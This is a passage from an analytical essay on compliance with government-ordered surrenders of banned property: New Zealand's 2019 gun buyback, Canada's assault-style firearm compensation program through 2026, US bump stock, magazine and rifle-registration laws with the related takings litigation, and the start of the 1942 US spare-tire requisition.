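The accounting firm KPMG set a base price for each make and model from its market value just before March 2019. Assessors judged each gun's condition, and the owner received 95 percent of the base price for a new or nearly new gun, 70 percent for a used one in working order, and 25 percent for one in poor condition.

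Assessors put 58 percent of the guns in the top condition category, 40 percent in the middle and 2 percent in the bottom. If a gun's condition was unrelated to its base value, owners received an average of about 84 percent of that value. In a survey at 19 collection events, 78 percent of respondents thought their payment was fair. But the researchers interviewed only people who had come to hand something in, so the survey didn't measure what holdouts thought of the prices.

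Owners of unusually valuable guns could pay NZ$138 to apply for an individual assessment. Dealers received only the cost of their stock, a less generous rule than Britain's, which gave them a reason to present stock as personal property. About 20 percent of dealers handed in supposedly personal guns at public events before the police blocked the practice.

Only license holders could receive compensation. Anyone else could hand in a gun under the amnesty without being prosecuted, but would not be paid. This rule was in line with advice from Australian officials.

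Most owners in New Zealand went to a collection event at a community hall or stadium. A typical event needed at least 16 police staff and nine contractors. Staff checked that each gun was unloaded, an assessor priced it, and a machine bent its barrel, receiver and stock. The police kept a gun intact only if the owner disputed the price. Valuing guns on the spot avoided the British problem of storing them for months while officials processed claims.

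New Zealand's first buyback events took place in July, and the deadline was December 20. Owners had handed in close to 20,000 guns by the halfway point, according to Newstalk ZB's *auditor general to assess effectiveness of gun buyback scheme*. The police count had reached 61,332 by February, so about two-thirds of the total came after the halfway point.

On December 2, with less than three weeks left, the police shut the public out of the online system. An outside contractor had changed it without their permission, and a user had opened 436 people's records, 34 of which included details such as bank account and firearms license numbers. The police believed that a single gun dealer had opened them. Owners continued to attend the events, where staff entered their details for them, but nobody measured how many others the breach put off.

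The police expected compensation to reach about NZ$120 million, within a budget of NZ$150 million. Administering the scheme cost up to NZ$35 million, nearly double the estimate, or about NZ$570 per gun. The national accident insurer agreed to contribute up to NZ$40 million after calculating that every dollar would save it NZ$1.76 in injury claims over 20 years.

### Between 26 and 112 percent

The number of guns handed in is slightly uncertain. 1News' *Gun buyback report finds effective managing by police* (2020) put it at over 50,000. The police total of 61,332 includes at least 2,717 altered guns that their owners kept, so people surrendered at most about 58,600.

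The size of the stock is far less certain, which accounts for the range of 26 to 112 percent. The compensation budget of NZ$150 million can't be used to narrow that range. At the average cost of about NZ$1,960 a gun, including parts, it would have paid for about 77,000 guns, less than a third of the highest estimate of the stock.

The range for compliance is even wider without the recorded military-style guns. Owners had handed in 10,009 of these and about 51,300 other guns. Estimates of how many unrecorded guns there were run from about 41,700 to 225,000, so compliance for them was anywhere from 23 to 123 percent.

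People could choose the estimate that suited them. The opposition party ACT, in *$139m gun buyback a disaster from start to finish*, compared the 61,332 guns handed in with a possible 240,000. A supporter could have used the lowest estimate to claim complete success. The economists who reviewed the figures thought confidence in the estimates would remain low even after a significant investment in improving them.

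The Auditor-General, John Ryan, concluded that the police had run the scheme well but that he could not determine whether it was value for money, because nobody knew how many banned guns were left. He recommended that the police try to find out how fully people had complied and whether the changes had made the country safer.

### What the records made possible

| | Britain, 1997–98 | New Zealand, 2019 |
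|---|---|---|
| Banned guns on record | Every lawful handgun, in local police files | About 15,000 military-style guns |
| Estimated stock | 200,000 | 54,910 to 240,000 |
| Surrendered or altered | 162,198 | 61,332 |
| Share of estimated stock | 81% | 26% to 112% |
| Recorded guns accounted for | All, in a small sample of police forces | 95% |

In both countries, the police accounted for nearly all the guns they had on record. They could approach owners by name, as New Zealand's police did when they telephoned people with endorsements. Owners who know that the police have a gun's serial number also have less hope of keeping it unnoticed. Sales records might allow the same kind of follow-up for AI chips.

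Registration may not fully explain the high compliance among owners of recorded guns. People who had applied for a certificate or an endorsement had already shown they were willing to deal with the police, and they might have complied at a higher rate anyway. Nobody can test this by comparing the two groups, because the compliance rate for New Zealand's unrecorded guns can't be calculated. But the records clearly gave the police a total to check surrenders against and a list of the guns still missing.

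In September 2019, while the surrender was still under way, New Zealand's government introduced a bill to register all firearms. A register would help with any later surrender, but it could not be used to work out how many banned rifles people had owned in March 2019, because anyone who had kept one past the deadline would have to admit an offense to register it. The December data breach also gave lawful owners a reason to worry about who might see their details.

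As in Victoria, a compliance rate based on a register leaves out the guns that owners never registered. Suppose a country has 100 registered guns and 50 unregistered ones, and owners hand in 95 registered guns and 5 unregistered ones. Compliance on the register is 95 percent, but owners still have a third of all the guns. In Britain, neither the certificate files nor the compensation claims included illegal handguns. Charles Clarke, a Home Office minister, told Parliament in 1999 that the ban had never been meant to solve armed crime in general, the vast majority of which involved illegal guns. It had removed one source of them, since thieves and others had obtained 305 handguns in 1997, mostly from private homes.

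## Canada's firearm ban and compensation program, 2020 to 2026

On May 1, 2020, less than two weeks after a gunman in Nova Scotia killed 22 people, the Canadian government banned more than 1,500 firearm models. Most were semi-automatic rifles, such as the AR-15 and the Ruger Mini-14. The government said it would pay the owners, but individuals across the country could not apply until January 2026. New Zealand had banned and collected similar rifles within a year.

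Canada meanwhile banned another 324 makes and models in December 2024 and 179 more in March 2025 (Government of Canada, 2025). Added to the original 2020 list, these bring the total to only about 2,000, while ministers and newspapers usually give 2,500. The totals differ because Public Safety Canada's *Assault-Style Firearms Compensation Program* now lists about 2,000 makes and models under the 2020 order alone, including some upper receivers, the part of a rifle that houses the bolt.

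### A fast ban and a long amnesty

The government could impose the 2020 ban quickly because Canadian law lets the federal cabinet classify firearms by regulation, without a vote in Parliament. Wayne MacKay, a law professor interviewed in *Opponents of assault-style firearm ban reach ‘end of the line’* (Otis, 2026), said that regulations let a government respond quickly to a risk, but that opponents think a matter this large belongs in legislation. Using regulation also meant that the ban took effect long before the government had worked out how to collect the guns or pay for them.

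An amnesty protected owners from prosecution while they waited. They could keep a banned gun locked up, but they could not sell it or take it to a shooting range. They could also give it to the police without compensation, export it, or have it permanently deactivated. Indigenous people with hunting rights, and others who hunted to feed their families, could keep using some of the banned rifles until they found a replacement.

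The amnesty was due to end on April 30, 2022. The government extended it to October 2023, then October 2025, then October 2026, and in June 2026 extended it again without a fixed end date. The ban stopped lawful sales and most lawful use from the first day, but the extensions meant that for more than six years it put no real pressure on owners to give up their guns. They lost almost nothing by keeping them, and after seeing several deadlines pass, they had little reason to expect the next one to hold.

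### The records Canada destroyed

Canada sorts legal guns into restricted ones, which owners must register, and non-restricted ones, which include most hunting rifles and shotguns. Until 2012 owners had to register non-restricted guns too. Parliament then abolished that part of the register, known as the long-gun registry, and ordered its records destroyed.

The AR-15 was a restricted gun before the ban, so in 2020 the police still knew who owned one. The Mini-14 had not been restricted, so its old registration records were gone, and anyone who bought one after 2012 had never needed to register it. Quebec later set up its own register of long guns, but elsewhere the government could closely count only the banned guns that had been restricted and had to guess how many others there were.

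Estimates of the number of affected guns differ widely. The government set aside money for 136,000 privately owned guns, according to CFJC Today's *Feds say more than 51,000 firearms reported as compensation program nears close* (2026). The Canadian Coalition for Firearm Rights (CCFR), which is leading the court challenge to the ban, complains that the official target has moved between 136,000, 151,000 and 155,000. The CCFR's own figure is over two million, which Wilson (2026) cites in *WITHDRAW from the ASFCP* without giving a basis.

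A rough check favors the official estimates. Federal lawyers told the Supreme Court of Canada that between 3 and 5 percent of gun owners had a model covered by the 2020 ban. Canada has about 2.3 million licensed gun owners, so the ban would have covered guns owned by 69,000 to 115,000 people. Those who later declared guns had an average of 1.8 each, which implies a total of about 120,000 to 205,000 guns. For the total to reach two million, 115,000 owners would need an average of at least 17 banned guns each, unless the later bans affected many more people. The check relies on the government's own percentage, and people who stayed away may own more guns than those who came forward.

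### Businesses, then Cape Breton

The government paid businesses first. Between November 2024 and April 2025, businesses claimed compensation for 12,195 guns, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress update of the Assault-Style Firearms Compensation Program*. That phase covered only models banned in 2020. In a second phase, which covered all three bans and closed on June 4, 2026, businesses claimed compensation for about 61,900 more. Businesses could also deactivate a gun instead of surrendering it, for C$400 or C$700 depending on the model.

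Dealers had strong reasons to claim compensation. They had paid for stock they could neither sell nor use, and each year of delay added to their storage costs. Private owners had less reason to claim, because they could leave a rifle in the safe and forget about it.

The government piloted the program for individuals in Cape Breton, Nova Scotia, for six weeks in the fall of 2025 and collected 25 guns. It had deliberately chosen an area with few license holders, so that number doesn't show what share of owners took part. But the pilot still had basic problems more than five years after the ban. In its review, *Assault-Style Firearms Compensation Program Pilot*, the Government of Canada admitted that owners had little time to respond, that parts of the online portal were confusing, and that people needed clearer instructions.

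### Ten weeks to declare

Individuals across Canada could declare their guns from January 19 to March 31, 2026. A declaration was only an application, and officials then had to check it and arrange an appointment for the owner to hand in the gun.

Owners declared about 22,000 guns in the first week, according to a news report on the website Unpublished. Over the next eight weeks the total rose by about 3,600 a week, to 51,000. Owners declared some 16,000 more in the last eight days. The Government of Canada's *Declaration period for the Assault-Style Firearms Compensation Program closing* (2026) reported over 67,000 guns from 37,869 owners, and late paperwork raised the final count to 68,717. That is 51 percent of the 136,000 the government had budgeted for, or 44 percent of 155,000.

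The last-minute rush shows that a deadline still prompted owners to act when missing it had a definite consequence, in this case losing the chance to be paid for firearms not declared by March 31.

Until then, owners also could not be sure that declaring a gun would get them paid. The government had allocated C$248.6 million for businesses and individuals together, according to the Government of Canada's *Assault-Style Firearms Compensation Program for businesses re-opens* (2026), and its guidance promised payment only "subject to availability of program funds." Wilson compared this to the Hunger Games, with owners competing for a share of a small fund. Gary Anandasangaree, the public safety minister, had said in January that there should be enough money and encouraged people to apply. The government announced in June that everyone who had declared a gun would be compensated if it passed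 validation, but both application periods had closed by then, so the promise came too late to help owners decide whether to apply.

### Declared, collected and paid for

In June the Government of Canada's *Firearms compensation program for businesses closes* (2026) announced that people had "declared, collected, or destroyed" over 142,000 guns. The total covers both businesses and individuals, and it includes guns still in their owners' homes as well as those held by police. Comparing it with the 136,000 estimate, which covers only individuals, would give a misleading compliance rate of 105 percent.

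| | Businesses | Individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Guns claimed or declared | 74,073 | 68,717 |
| Guns officially reported as collected | over 12,000, first phase only | no total published |
| Recorded payments | about C$100 million | about C$59 million |

The payment figures come from *Public Safety Canada lists $58.4 million in buyback payouts to gun owners*, a report by the right-wing outlet Rebel News, which drew them from the department's disclosures. They run to the end of September 2026 and add up to about C$159 million. If that total is nearly complete, the program did not run out of money for compensation.

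As of late November, the government had not disclosed how many guns individuals had handed in before the program ended in October, according to *Bilan du gouvernement Carney en matière de contrôle des armes à feu* (2026), an assessment by the gun-control group PolySeSouvient. Blacklock's Reporter's *Find 41% Of Banned Firearms* (2026) puts the share handed in at 41 percent, based on government records. If that is 41 percent of 136,000 guns, the total would be about 56,000.

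This is plausible, because the program did not operate in Alberta or Saskatchewan. Owners there had declared about 8,600 guns, which PolySeSouvient lists as uncollected. Without those guns, individuals could have handed in at most about 60,000 under the program, or 44 percent of the 136,000. That would leave them with at least 76,000 banned guns, minus any they had exported, deactivated or given up without payment.

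The compliance rate is not yet known, because the amnesty still protects people who kept their guns and they have not broken the law. The rate will depend on what they do when the amnesty ends.

### Provinces, territories and police

Canada's federal Parliament makes the criminal law, so no province can legalize a banned gun. A province therefore has less power than an Australian state, but it can still make collection very difficult because the federal government depends on local police and other agents to receive the guns.

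Alberta and Saskatchewan passed laws that regulate anyone who collects guns for the federal program and require them to have a provincial license. As a result, an owner in Calgary could declare a rifle on time and still have nowhere to take it. The June promise to pay everyone who had declared did little to help these owners.

Other governments objected without blocking the program. The Government of Yukon (2026) restated its opposition in October. It had joined the Northwest Territories and Nunavut in asking for a northern exemption or a plan suited to life in the North. It also introduced a bill to create an official advocate for gun owners. Quebec's government agreed to help with collection, but the council of L'Islet, a Quebec municipality, passed a resolution against the program (Soucy, 2026, *L’Islet s’oppose au programme fédéral de rachat des armes à feu*).

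The Government of Canada's *Number of assault-style firearms declared by province and territory* (2026) gives some idea of how much this opposition mattered. Owners in British Columbia declared 15,600 guns, more than twice Alberta's 7,334, although British Columbia has only slightly more people. That looks like an effect of Alberta's resistance, though Albertan owners may already have been more hostile to the ban. Quebec cooperated and has far more people than British Columbia, but its owners declared only 9,801 guns. It is hard to say more without knowing how many banned guns each province had.

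The federal government reached collection agreements with the police in Winnipeg, Halifax and Cape Breton, but many forces elsewhere were unwilling to take part. In *Delays over federal gun 'buyback' program contributed to 'diminished' support, minister says* (Taylor, 2026), Anandasangaree acknowledged that the government's slow launch had contributed to the loss of police support and had confused the public.

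The minister is probably right about the delay, though its effect is hard to separate from those of the other problems. PolySeSouvient blames misinformation from the gun lobby and obstruction by the two provinces, but the delay gave opponents nearly six years to organize and the provinces time to write their laws. Owners could also hope that a Conservative government would reverse the ban after the 2025 election. An offer of payment in the summer of 2020 would have come before most of this, though the missing records would still have been a problem.

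### The call to withdraw

On March 19, 2026, twelve days before declarations closed, the Supreme Court agreed to hear the challenge to the 2020 ban. The CCFR immediately urged owners who had declared their guns to withdraw from the program, which its terms allowed until the moment of collection. Wilson gave owners the telephone number to call and said they could instead wait for the government to contact them and refuse an appointment. She argued that a victory in court would not help people who had already surrendered their guns, and that reducing the program's numbers was essential.

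Whether waiting made financial sense depended on how much an owner valued the gun. Suppose the program would pay C$1,300 for a rifle, roughly the average for businesses, and the rifle would be worth C$2,000 to its owner if it became legal again. An owner who surrenders it gets C$1,300, while one who keeps it has a rifle worth C$2,000 if the courts strike down the ban and nothing if it must later be given up without compensation. Waiting is worth more on average only if the challenge has more than a 65 percent chance of success, and two courts had already rejected it. For a rifle worth C$5,000 to its owner, the threshold drops to 26 percent. Wilson also left out that an owner who had taken the money could put it toward a replacement if the ban was struck down.

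Declaring a gun by March 31 was better than not declaring it, since it kept both options open until the collection appointment. But by the official estimate, owners did not declare about half of the guns. Some had perhaps not heard of the program or were put off by the portal, and others rejected the program on principle. For the owner of a Mini-14 that was not in any register, declaring also meant telling the government about a gun it could not otherwise trace.

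It isn't clear how many people withdrew. The government has not published a count, and some owners may simply have skipped their appointments. The rush of declarations in the final week continued despite the news from the court and the CCFR's appeal.

### Before the Supreme Court

The Supreme Court heard the case on November 9 and 10, 2026. It had not ruled by November 27, when Bulowski (2026) reported in *Supreme Court to have final say on federal firearms ban* that gun owners in the Northwest Territories were still waiting. The decision should come in 2027.

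As in Frederick Campbell's gold case, the dispute is over who had the power to give the order. The law forbids the cabinet from banning a gun by regulation if the cabinet considers it "reasonable for use in Canada for hunting or sporting purposes." The challengers argue that many of the banned guns were plainly used for hunting and sport, and that the lower courts never examined this. Alberta, Saskatchewan and Ontario support them.

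The government responds that reasonableness includes public safety. According to The Canadian Press' *Legal battle over federal firearms ban heads to Supreme Court of Canada* (2026), government lawyers concede that some people used these guns lawfully, but argue that the guns can make mass shootings deadlier and that thousands of other models remain available to hunters and sport shooters. The Federal Court accepted the government's position in 2023, and three Federal Court of Appeal judges unanimously did the same in April 2025. The appeal court's chief justice, Yves de Montigny, acknowledged that the ban might make no sense from a hunter's point of view alone, but held that the cabinet could also weigh how quickly a gun can kill large numbers of people.

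The availability of other guns helps the government in court but weakens the safety argument for the ban. PolySeSouvient points out that Canadians can still buy the SKS, a Soviet-designed semi-automatic rifle, and that it is the model used most often in recent Canadian mass shootings and killings of police officers. The government has referred the SKS to a review, but the review's advisory group had not met by November. Frank Caputo, the Conservative public safety critic, also criticizes the program, but he wants the compensation money to go toward pursuing criminals and hiring federal police, according to CJME.

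The appeal covers only the 2020 order. Edward Burlew, a lawyer for a shooting association that intervened in the case, told Bulowski that the 2024 and 2025 bans would probably also be struck down if that order was. If the government lost, Parliament could still pass the same ban as a statute, but the government would have to start again with owners whose decision to wait had turned out to be right.

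### What owners who waited may lose

The amnesty now lasts until 90 days after the Supreme Court's ruling, but the government has not extended the compensation program to match. Anandasangaree confirmed on October 27 that the program was nearing its end (Dhaliwal, 2026, *Will Ottawa force gun owners to surrender firearms without pay?*). Rod Giltaca, the CCFR's president, predicted that the government would not extend it. If the Court upholds the ban, anyone who kept a banned gun will have about three months to deactivate it at their own expense, export it, or give it to the police without compensation. Those who do none of these risk prosecution and the loss of their gun license.

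These owners had no constitutional right to compensation. Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms does not protect property, and the rest of the constitution has no equivalent of the US Fifth Amendment, which requires the federal government to pay for property it takes. Canadian courts do presume that Parliament intends to pay. In 1978 the Supreme Court ordered compensation for Manitoba Fisheries, a company that had lost its whole business to a federal monopoly, because the statute did not clearly rule it out. But in *Authorson*, a 2003 case about money that the government owed to disabled veterans, the same court held that Parliament can take property without paying if it says so clearly enough.

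Gun owners would also have to show that the government had taken their property, and a ban that lets them export or deactivate a gun looks more like a restriction on its use than a taking of property. An owner who turned down C$1,300 in compensation in 2026 could sue for it later but would probably lose.

If the government wins, it could reopen the program, but, as with late gold in 1934, that would reward people for holding out, and it would make the next deadline even less believable. If it instead pays nothing, it will have to collect tens of thousands of guns from the owners who were least willing to sell them, many of whom it can't identify. It will have to do this across the country, including in two provinces whose governments refused to help even when owners were being offered money.

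## American bans without payment: bump stocks, magazines and registration laws

Canadian owners who turned down compensation may soon have to give up their guns without payment. In the United States, several bans never offered owners any money. The largest was a federal rule against bump stocks, and state laws have restricted large magazines and certain rifles, also without compensation.

On October 1, 2017, a gunman in Las Vegas used rifles with bump stocks to kill 58 people and wound about 500. A bump stock replaces the fixed stock of a semi-automatic rifle with one that slides. Recoil drives the rifle back, the shooter's forward hand pushes it out again, and the trigger keeps hitting a finger that hardly moves, so the rifle fires almost as fast as a machine gun.

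Congress banned private possession of machine guns in 1986, except for those already lawfully owned. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) wrote ten letters between 2008 and 2017 advising that particular bump stocks were not machine guns. The government reversed that position on December 26, 2018, at President Donald Trump's direction. Owners had until March 26, 2019, to destroy their bump stocks or leave them at an ATF office. After that, possession carried up to ten years in prison.

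In the 2018 rule, ATF rejected compensation on the ground that only Congress could offer it. Money was probably not the main obstacle. At ATF's average retail prices, $320 for devices from the first two years and $213 for later ones, buying every bump stock in its highest estimate would have cost about $118 million. (ATF's own total of $102.5 million covers only seven of the eight years of sales.)

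### A guess at the stock

ATF put the number in public hands at between 280,000 and 520,000. It had no records of buyers. The low figure assumes sales of 35,000 a year from 2010 to 2017, based on a local newspaper article from 2011. For the high figure, ATF kept that rate for the first two years and used 75,000 a year for the next six. It reached 75,000 by multiplying retailers by their assumed annual sales:

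(4 × 4,400) + (755 × 60) + (1,511 × 8) = 74,988

ATF knew of the four large retailers. For the others, it counted gun dealers with websites, assumed that a third of them were mid-sized, and assumed that each mid-sized dealer sold as many devices as one shop that a member of the public had mentioned. The 755 mid-sized dealers account for 60 percent of the annual total. If they had sold 30 devices each instead of 60, the high estimate would fall to about 384,000.

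ATF also underestimated unsold stock. It valued a large retailer's inventory at $35,000, or roughly 160 devices. When the deadline arrived, one Texas dealer, RW Arms, had 73,000 in storage. They belonged to Slide Fire, the main manufacturer, which had stopped taking orders in May 2018 and sent its remaining stock to RW Arms to sell.

### Why nobody could count compliance

By April 4, 2019, people had abandoned 582 bump stocks to ATF, according to records that The Washington Times (2019) obtained. ATF was holding another 98 as evidence for owners who wanted them back if the courts blocked the ban. People eventually handed in about 965, according to the Federal Register (2026). That was between 0.2 and 0.3 percent of the estimated total.

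That percentage excludes bump stocks that owners destroyed themselves, as ATF encouraged them to do. Most were plastic, so owners could break them with a hammer and put the pieces in the trash, and they did not have to tell anyone. An ATF spokesman told the Toledo Blade (2019) that the number abandoned to the agency would not accurately measure compliance.

Slide Fire destroyed the 73,000 bump stocks at RW Arms and another 12,000 at its factory. Its chief executive stated that an ATF agent had refused to take the devices at RW Arms and offered only to supervise their destruction. With the 965 and about 1,000 that Washington State bought from owners, the known total is roughly 87,000, or 17 to 31 percent of the estimated stock. But almost all of these were one company's unsold inventory, which ATF's estimate may not have included. The rate for ordinary owners could be from under 1 percent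 to nearly 100 percent.

Alan Gottlieb, founder of the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, told The Washington Times that he had traveled around the country and met nobody who had turned in a bump stock. This is weak evidence of defiance, because owners could also comply by destroying the devices at home. He also suggested that most owners didn't know about the rule, which is plausible because ATF had no list of owners to contact.

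Owners who kept a bump stock faced little risk. The first known federal prosecution for possessing one came in September 2019, six months after the deadline.

Gun-rights advocates had advised owners to wait for the courts, and they turned out to be right. In *Garland v. Cargill*, decided on June 14, 2024, the Supreme Court held that ATF had exceeded its authority, because a rifle with an ordinary bump stock still fires only one shot for each function of the trigger and so is not a machine gun. People who had hidden their bump stocks for five years now owned them lawfully. ATF offered to return the devices people had handed in, but owners who had destroyed theirs to comply with the rule had nothing to reclaim. ATF removed the bump stock definition from its regulations in May 2026.

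### Magazines in New Jersey and California

New Jersey banned magazines holding more than ten rounds in June 2018 and gave owners 180 days to comply. They could hand a magazine to the police, sell it to someone who could lawfully own it, or permanently alter it to hold ten rounds. They could also register and keep a gun whose magazine could not be altered.

Soon after the December deadline, a gun-rights news site reported that it could not find a police force in the state that had received any magazines. As with bump stocks, some owners may have complied in other ways. An owner with a $15 magazine had little reason to drive to a police station when he could block it at home or leave it with a relative in Pennsylvania. The number of magazines in the state was also unknown, because magazines generally have no serial numbers and the state had never recorded who owned them.

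California had long prohibited the sale of large magazines but let existing owners keep theirs. AmmoLand's *SCOTUS Once Again Punts on Duncan v. Bonta* (2026) recounts that in 2016 voters approved Proposition 63, which banned possession too. Federal judge Roger Benitez blocked the possession ban in 2017, just before it was due to take effect. In 2019 he struck down the sales ban as well, and for about a week Californians could lawfully buy new large magazines and bought many of them. California therefore has no compliance rate, and the attempted ban probably left more large magazines in the state than before.

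In July 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled that New Jersey's limits on magazines and rifles violate the Second Amendment right to bear arms (Edwards, 2026, *Third Circuit Says Ban on 'Assault Weapons' and 'Large Capacity' Magazines*). The Ninth Circuit had upheld California's magazine law in 2025, and the challengers to that law have asked the Supreme Court to resolve the conflict (NRA-ILA, 2026, *Supplemental Brief Filed in NRA-Supported Duncan v. Bonta Highlights Circuit Split*). If the Court declines to hear their case, California owners will have to alter their magazines, destroy them, send them out of state or give them to the police.

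### Registering rifles in New York and Connecticut

After a gunman killed 26 people at a Connecticut school in December 2012, New York and Connecticut banned sales of more types of "assault weapon," a legal term for semi-automatic guns with certain military-style features. Existing owners could keep theirs but had to register them.

In New York, 23,847 people had registered 44,485 guns by June 2015, when the state released the figures after a lawsuit. Critics compared the number of guns with an industry estimate of about one million, which gives a compliance rate of 4 percent. The industry estimate looks high, because New York had already restricted many such guns for more than a decade, and owners could avoid registration by removing the features the law covered or by selling the rifle out of state. Still, the true total would have to be below 90,000 for at least half of the guns to have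 been registered.

Connecticut's police had received 47,916 registration applications by the end of 2013. Estimates of guns still unregistered ranged from about 50,000 to 350,000. If each application covered one gun, compliance was between about 12 and 49 percent. The higher estimates came from the gun industry, which opposed the law, but the state had no better count of its own.

| Law | What owners had to do | Recorded response | Estimated stock | Share of stock |
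|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal bump stock rule, 2018 | Destroy or hand in | 965 handed to ATF | 280,000 to 520,000 | 0.2% to 0.3% handed in; compliance unknown |
| New Jersey magazines, 2018 | Hand in, sell or alter | No reliable count | Unknown | Unknown |
| New York rifles, 2013 | Register | 44,485 registered | About 1 million | 4% |
| Connecticut rifles, 2013 | Register | 47,916 applications | 98,000 to 398,000 | 12% to 49% |

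Connecticut's ban and one from Cook County, Illinois, are now before the Supreme Court. The justices seemed split at the argument on December 2, according to Scripps News' *Supreme Court seems split on whether assault weapons bans violate the Second Amendment* (2026). The Court is considering whether the bans violate the Second Amendment, not whether owners should be paid.

### Why the courts denied payment

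Owners argued that the bump stock rule and the magazine laws were takings. At first they mostly lost, on three different grounds.

The broadest ground for denying compensation was the police power. In *McCutchen v. United States* (Kaplan, 2019), a judge of the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the federal government, held that the government owed nothing because it had prohibited bump stocks to protect the public rather than taken them for public use.

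In 2021 the Federal Circuit upheld the result for a narrower reason. Roy McCutchen and a Kentucky gun dealer had accepted, for purposes of their claim, that ATF's rule was a valid reading of the 1986 machine gun ban. Because all the bump stocks in question dated from after 1986, the court reasoned that an owner's title had never included a right to keep one if ATF validly classified it as a machine gun. ATF's earlier letters made no difference, because its public handbook warned that it could correct a mistaken classification.

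The majority declined to decide whether a police power purpose meant that there was no taking. In *McCutchen v. United States* (available on FindLaw), they pointed out that the Supreme Court treats "public use" as being as broad as the police power. If a police power purpose ruled out a taking, it would be hard to say when the government would ever have to pay for property it took. Judge Evan Wallach, a member of the panel, agreed only with the result. He would have relied on the police power, and worried that the majority's approach might give dangerous weapons a protection meant mainly for land.

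Inverse Condemnation, a blog on property law, objects that the police power argument fails to account for *Armstrong v. United States* (1960). In that case, the Supreme Court said that the Takings Clause stops the government from making a few people bear costs that the whole public should bear. The public may well have been right to want bump stocks gone after the Las Vegas shooting, but that doesn't explain why McCutchen should pay. I think that is the right question to ask about goods that people bought lawfully and used harmlessly, though it doesn't settle where the government's duty to pay should end.

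In December 2018 the Third Circuit rejected a takings claim against New Jersey's ten-round magazine limit because owners could still sell their larger magazines, alter them or, in some cases, register them. A magazine altered to hold ten rounds still works, so the law had not destroyed its use. Judge Stephanos Bibas dissented, but on Second Amendment grounds. The Third Circuit upheld the law again in 2020, and the Supreme Court vacated that ruling in 2022 after changing the test for Second Amendment cases.

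In California, Benitez had ruled for the owners on the takings claim as well. The Ninth Circuit reversed that ruling in 2021, in *Duncan v. Bonta*. It noted that owners could alter their magazines, sell them to a dealer or move them out of state, and reasoned that a state need not pay every owner whenever it adds something, such as a drug, to its list of contraband. The Supreme Court vacated this decision too.

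The clearest dissent on compensation came in a case about Maryland's own bump stock ban. In 2020 the Fourth Circuit ruled two to one that the state owed nothing, because neither it nor anyone else had acquired the devices. Judge Julius Richardson dissented, arguing that a law that forces people to give up possession of their property takes it from them, whether or not the state wants to keep it. This is hard to dispute from the owner's side, since the owner loses the bump stock whether it is destroyed or kept by the government.

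### The bump stock claims return

McCutchen had lost on the assumption that bump stocks were machine guns, which *Cargill* rejected. If bump stocks were never machine guns, the 1986 ban had never limited anyone's title to them. The Court of Federal Claims reopened a similar case in September 2024 and allowed the takings claim to proceed in *The Modern Sportsman, LLC v. United States* (Smith, 2025).

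The government argued that it had not seized anything, because the owners had destroyed the devices themselves. Judge Loren Smith answered that a legal demand backed by penalties is enough for a taking, as the Supreme Court had held in *Horne*, a case about raisins. The government also argued that the rule only explained an existing ban. Smith pointed out that ATF had assured owners they would not be criminals before the deadline, which could be true only if the rule created a new duty. A month later, in *Lane v. United States*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas reached the same result for a man who had owned three bump stocks.

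In both cases the government withdrew its police power argument. Smith observed that this power belongs to the legislature, and Congress had not banned bump stocks. If Congress banned them, the question the Federal Circuit left open would arise again.

Owners have a better claim because the ATF rule was unlawful. In 2024 the Federal Circuit held, in *Darby Development*, that an official acting within the normal scope of his duties can make the government liable for a taking even if the action turns out to be illegal. ATF regulates firearms, so its rule met that test. In 1933, by contrast, Frederick Campbell risked getting nothing for his gold if he surrendered it on the order of the wrong official.

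Slide Fire's claim shows how much an unpaid ban might eventually cost. The company values its 85,000 bump stocks at $350 to $1,200 each, or $30 million to $102 million in total. The top figure is close to the retail cost of all the bump stocks in ATF's high estimate. It is probably far too high, since PBS's *Bump stocks are turned in or destroyed as ban takes effect* reported that they sold for around $150 to $250. In *The Modern Sportsman, LLC v. United States* (Smith, 2026), the court let this claim proceed, along with claims for the cost of destroying the devices and the lost value of the company's patents.

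These rulings let the owners continue their lawsuits but do not award them any money. If the owners win, Slide Fire will be able to prove its losses more easily than most, because federal agents watched it destroy 73,000 devices, while someone who broke a single bump stock at home in 2019 may have no proof.

### Payment and the other causes

Washington State provides the best comparison between paid and unpaid surrender. It set aside $150,000 to buy bump stocks for $150 each before the federal deadline. The money ran out within weeks, after owners had handed in about 1,000. ATF collected slightly fewer nationwide. Washington has about 2.3 percent of the US population, so the same rate of surrender across the country would have brought in around 43,000, and perhaps more if the money had lasted.

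Payment clearly led owners to hand in more bump stocks, but it may not have raised compliance by as much. An owner had to hand in an intact device to receive $150, whereas an unpaid owner could comply by destroying it at home. Some of the owners who sold their bump stocks to Washington State would probably have destroyed them without payment. The state's police may also have been easier to reach than an ATF office.

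The registration laws suggest that the lack of payment only partly explains low compliance. Owners in New York and Connecticut could keep their rifles if they registered them, so they lost no property, but many still seem not to have registered. Some feared that a register would later help the state collect the guns. Several New York sheriffs also said publicly that they would not enforce the law.

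Canada offered payment, but by the official estimate individuals declared only about half of their banned guns. Like the American governments, Canada had no register of most of these guns, and owners could hope that a court would strike down the ban. The American governments offered no payment, but they also lacked records and enforced the rules lightly, and the law was unsettled. We therefore can't tell from the American cases how many owners would have complied if the governments had paid and nothing else had changed.

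## US spare tires in 1942 and Danish mink in 2020

ATF had no list of bump stock owners, and the owners needed nothing from ATF, so most of them could safely ignore the agency. In 1942 the US government had no list of people with spare tires, but motorists needed gasoline, which it was about to ration nationwide. It refused a ration to anyone who owned more than five tires per car. Denmark had an easier job when it ordered farmers to kill all their mink in 2020, because there were only about 1,000 mink farms and officials knew where they were.

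### Why the government wanted used tires

Japan captured Singapore in February 1942 and soon controlled almost all of Southeast Asia's rubber. Field (2025), in *The World War II U.S. Rubber Famine*, puts the loss at 97 percent of the US supply of natural rubber. The government's stockpile peaked in April at 634,152 long tons, less than ten months' consumption at the 1941 rate. About 70 percent of the rubber Americans used went into tires.

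Meanwhile, many usable tires were sitting in garages. A wartime newspaper report, *Civilian Tyres* (Papers Past), described a $150 million federal fund for buying tires from anyone who wanted to sell. Nobody knew how many spares there were, but a common estimate was that people had bought several million before the Pacific war, expecting prices to rise. The government gave assurances that it did not plan to demand the tires.

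By October 18, 1942, Leon Henderson, who ran the Office of Price Administration (OPA), the wartime rationing agency, had told motorists to get rid of their extra tires before they applied for gasoline. If they didn't, OPA would turn down their applications.

OPA wanted the tires to ration to drivers with essential work. This made the plan partly a requisition, so it could succeed even if a fair number of owners cheated.

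### From the garage to the ration book

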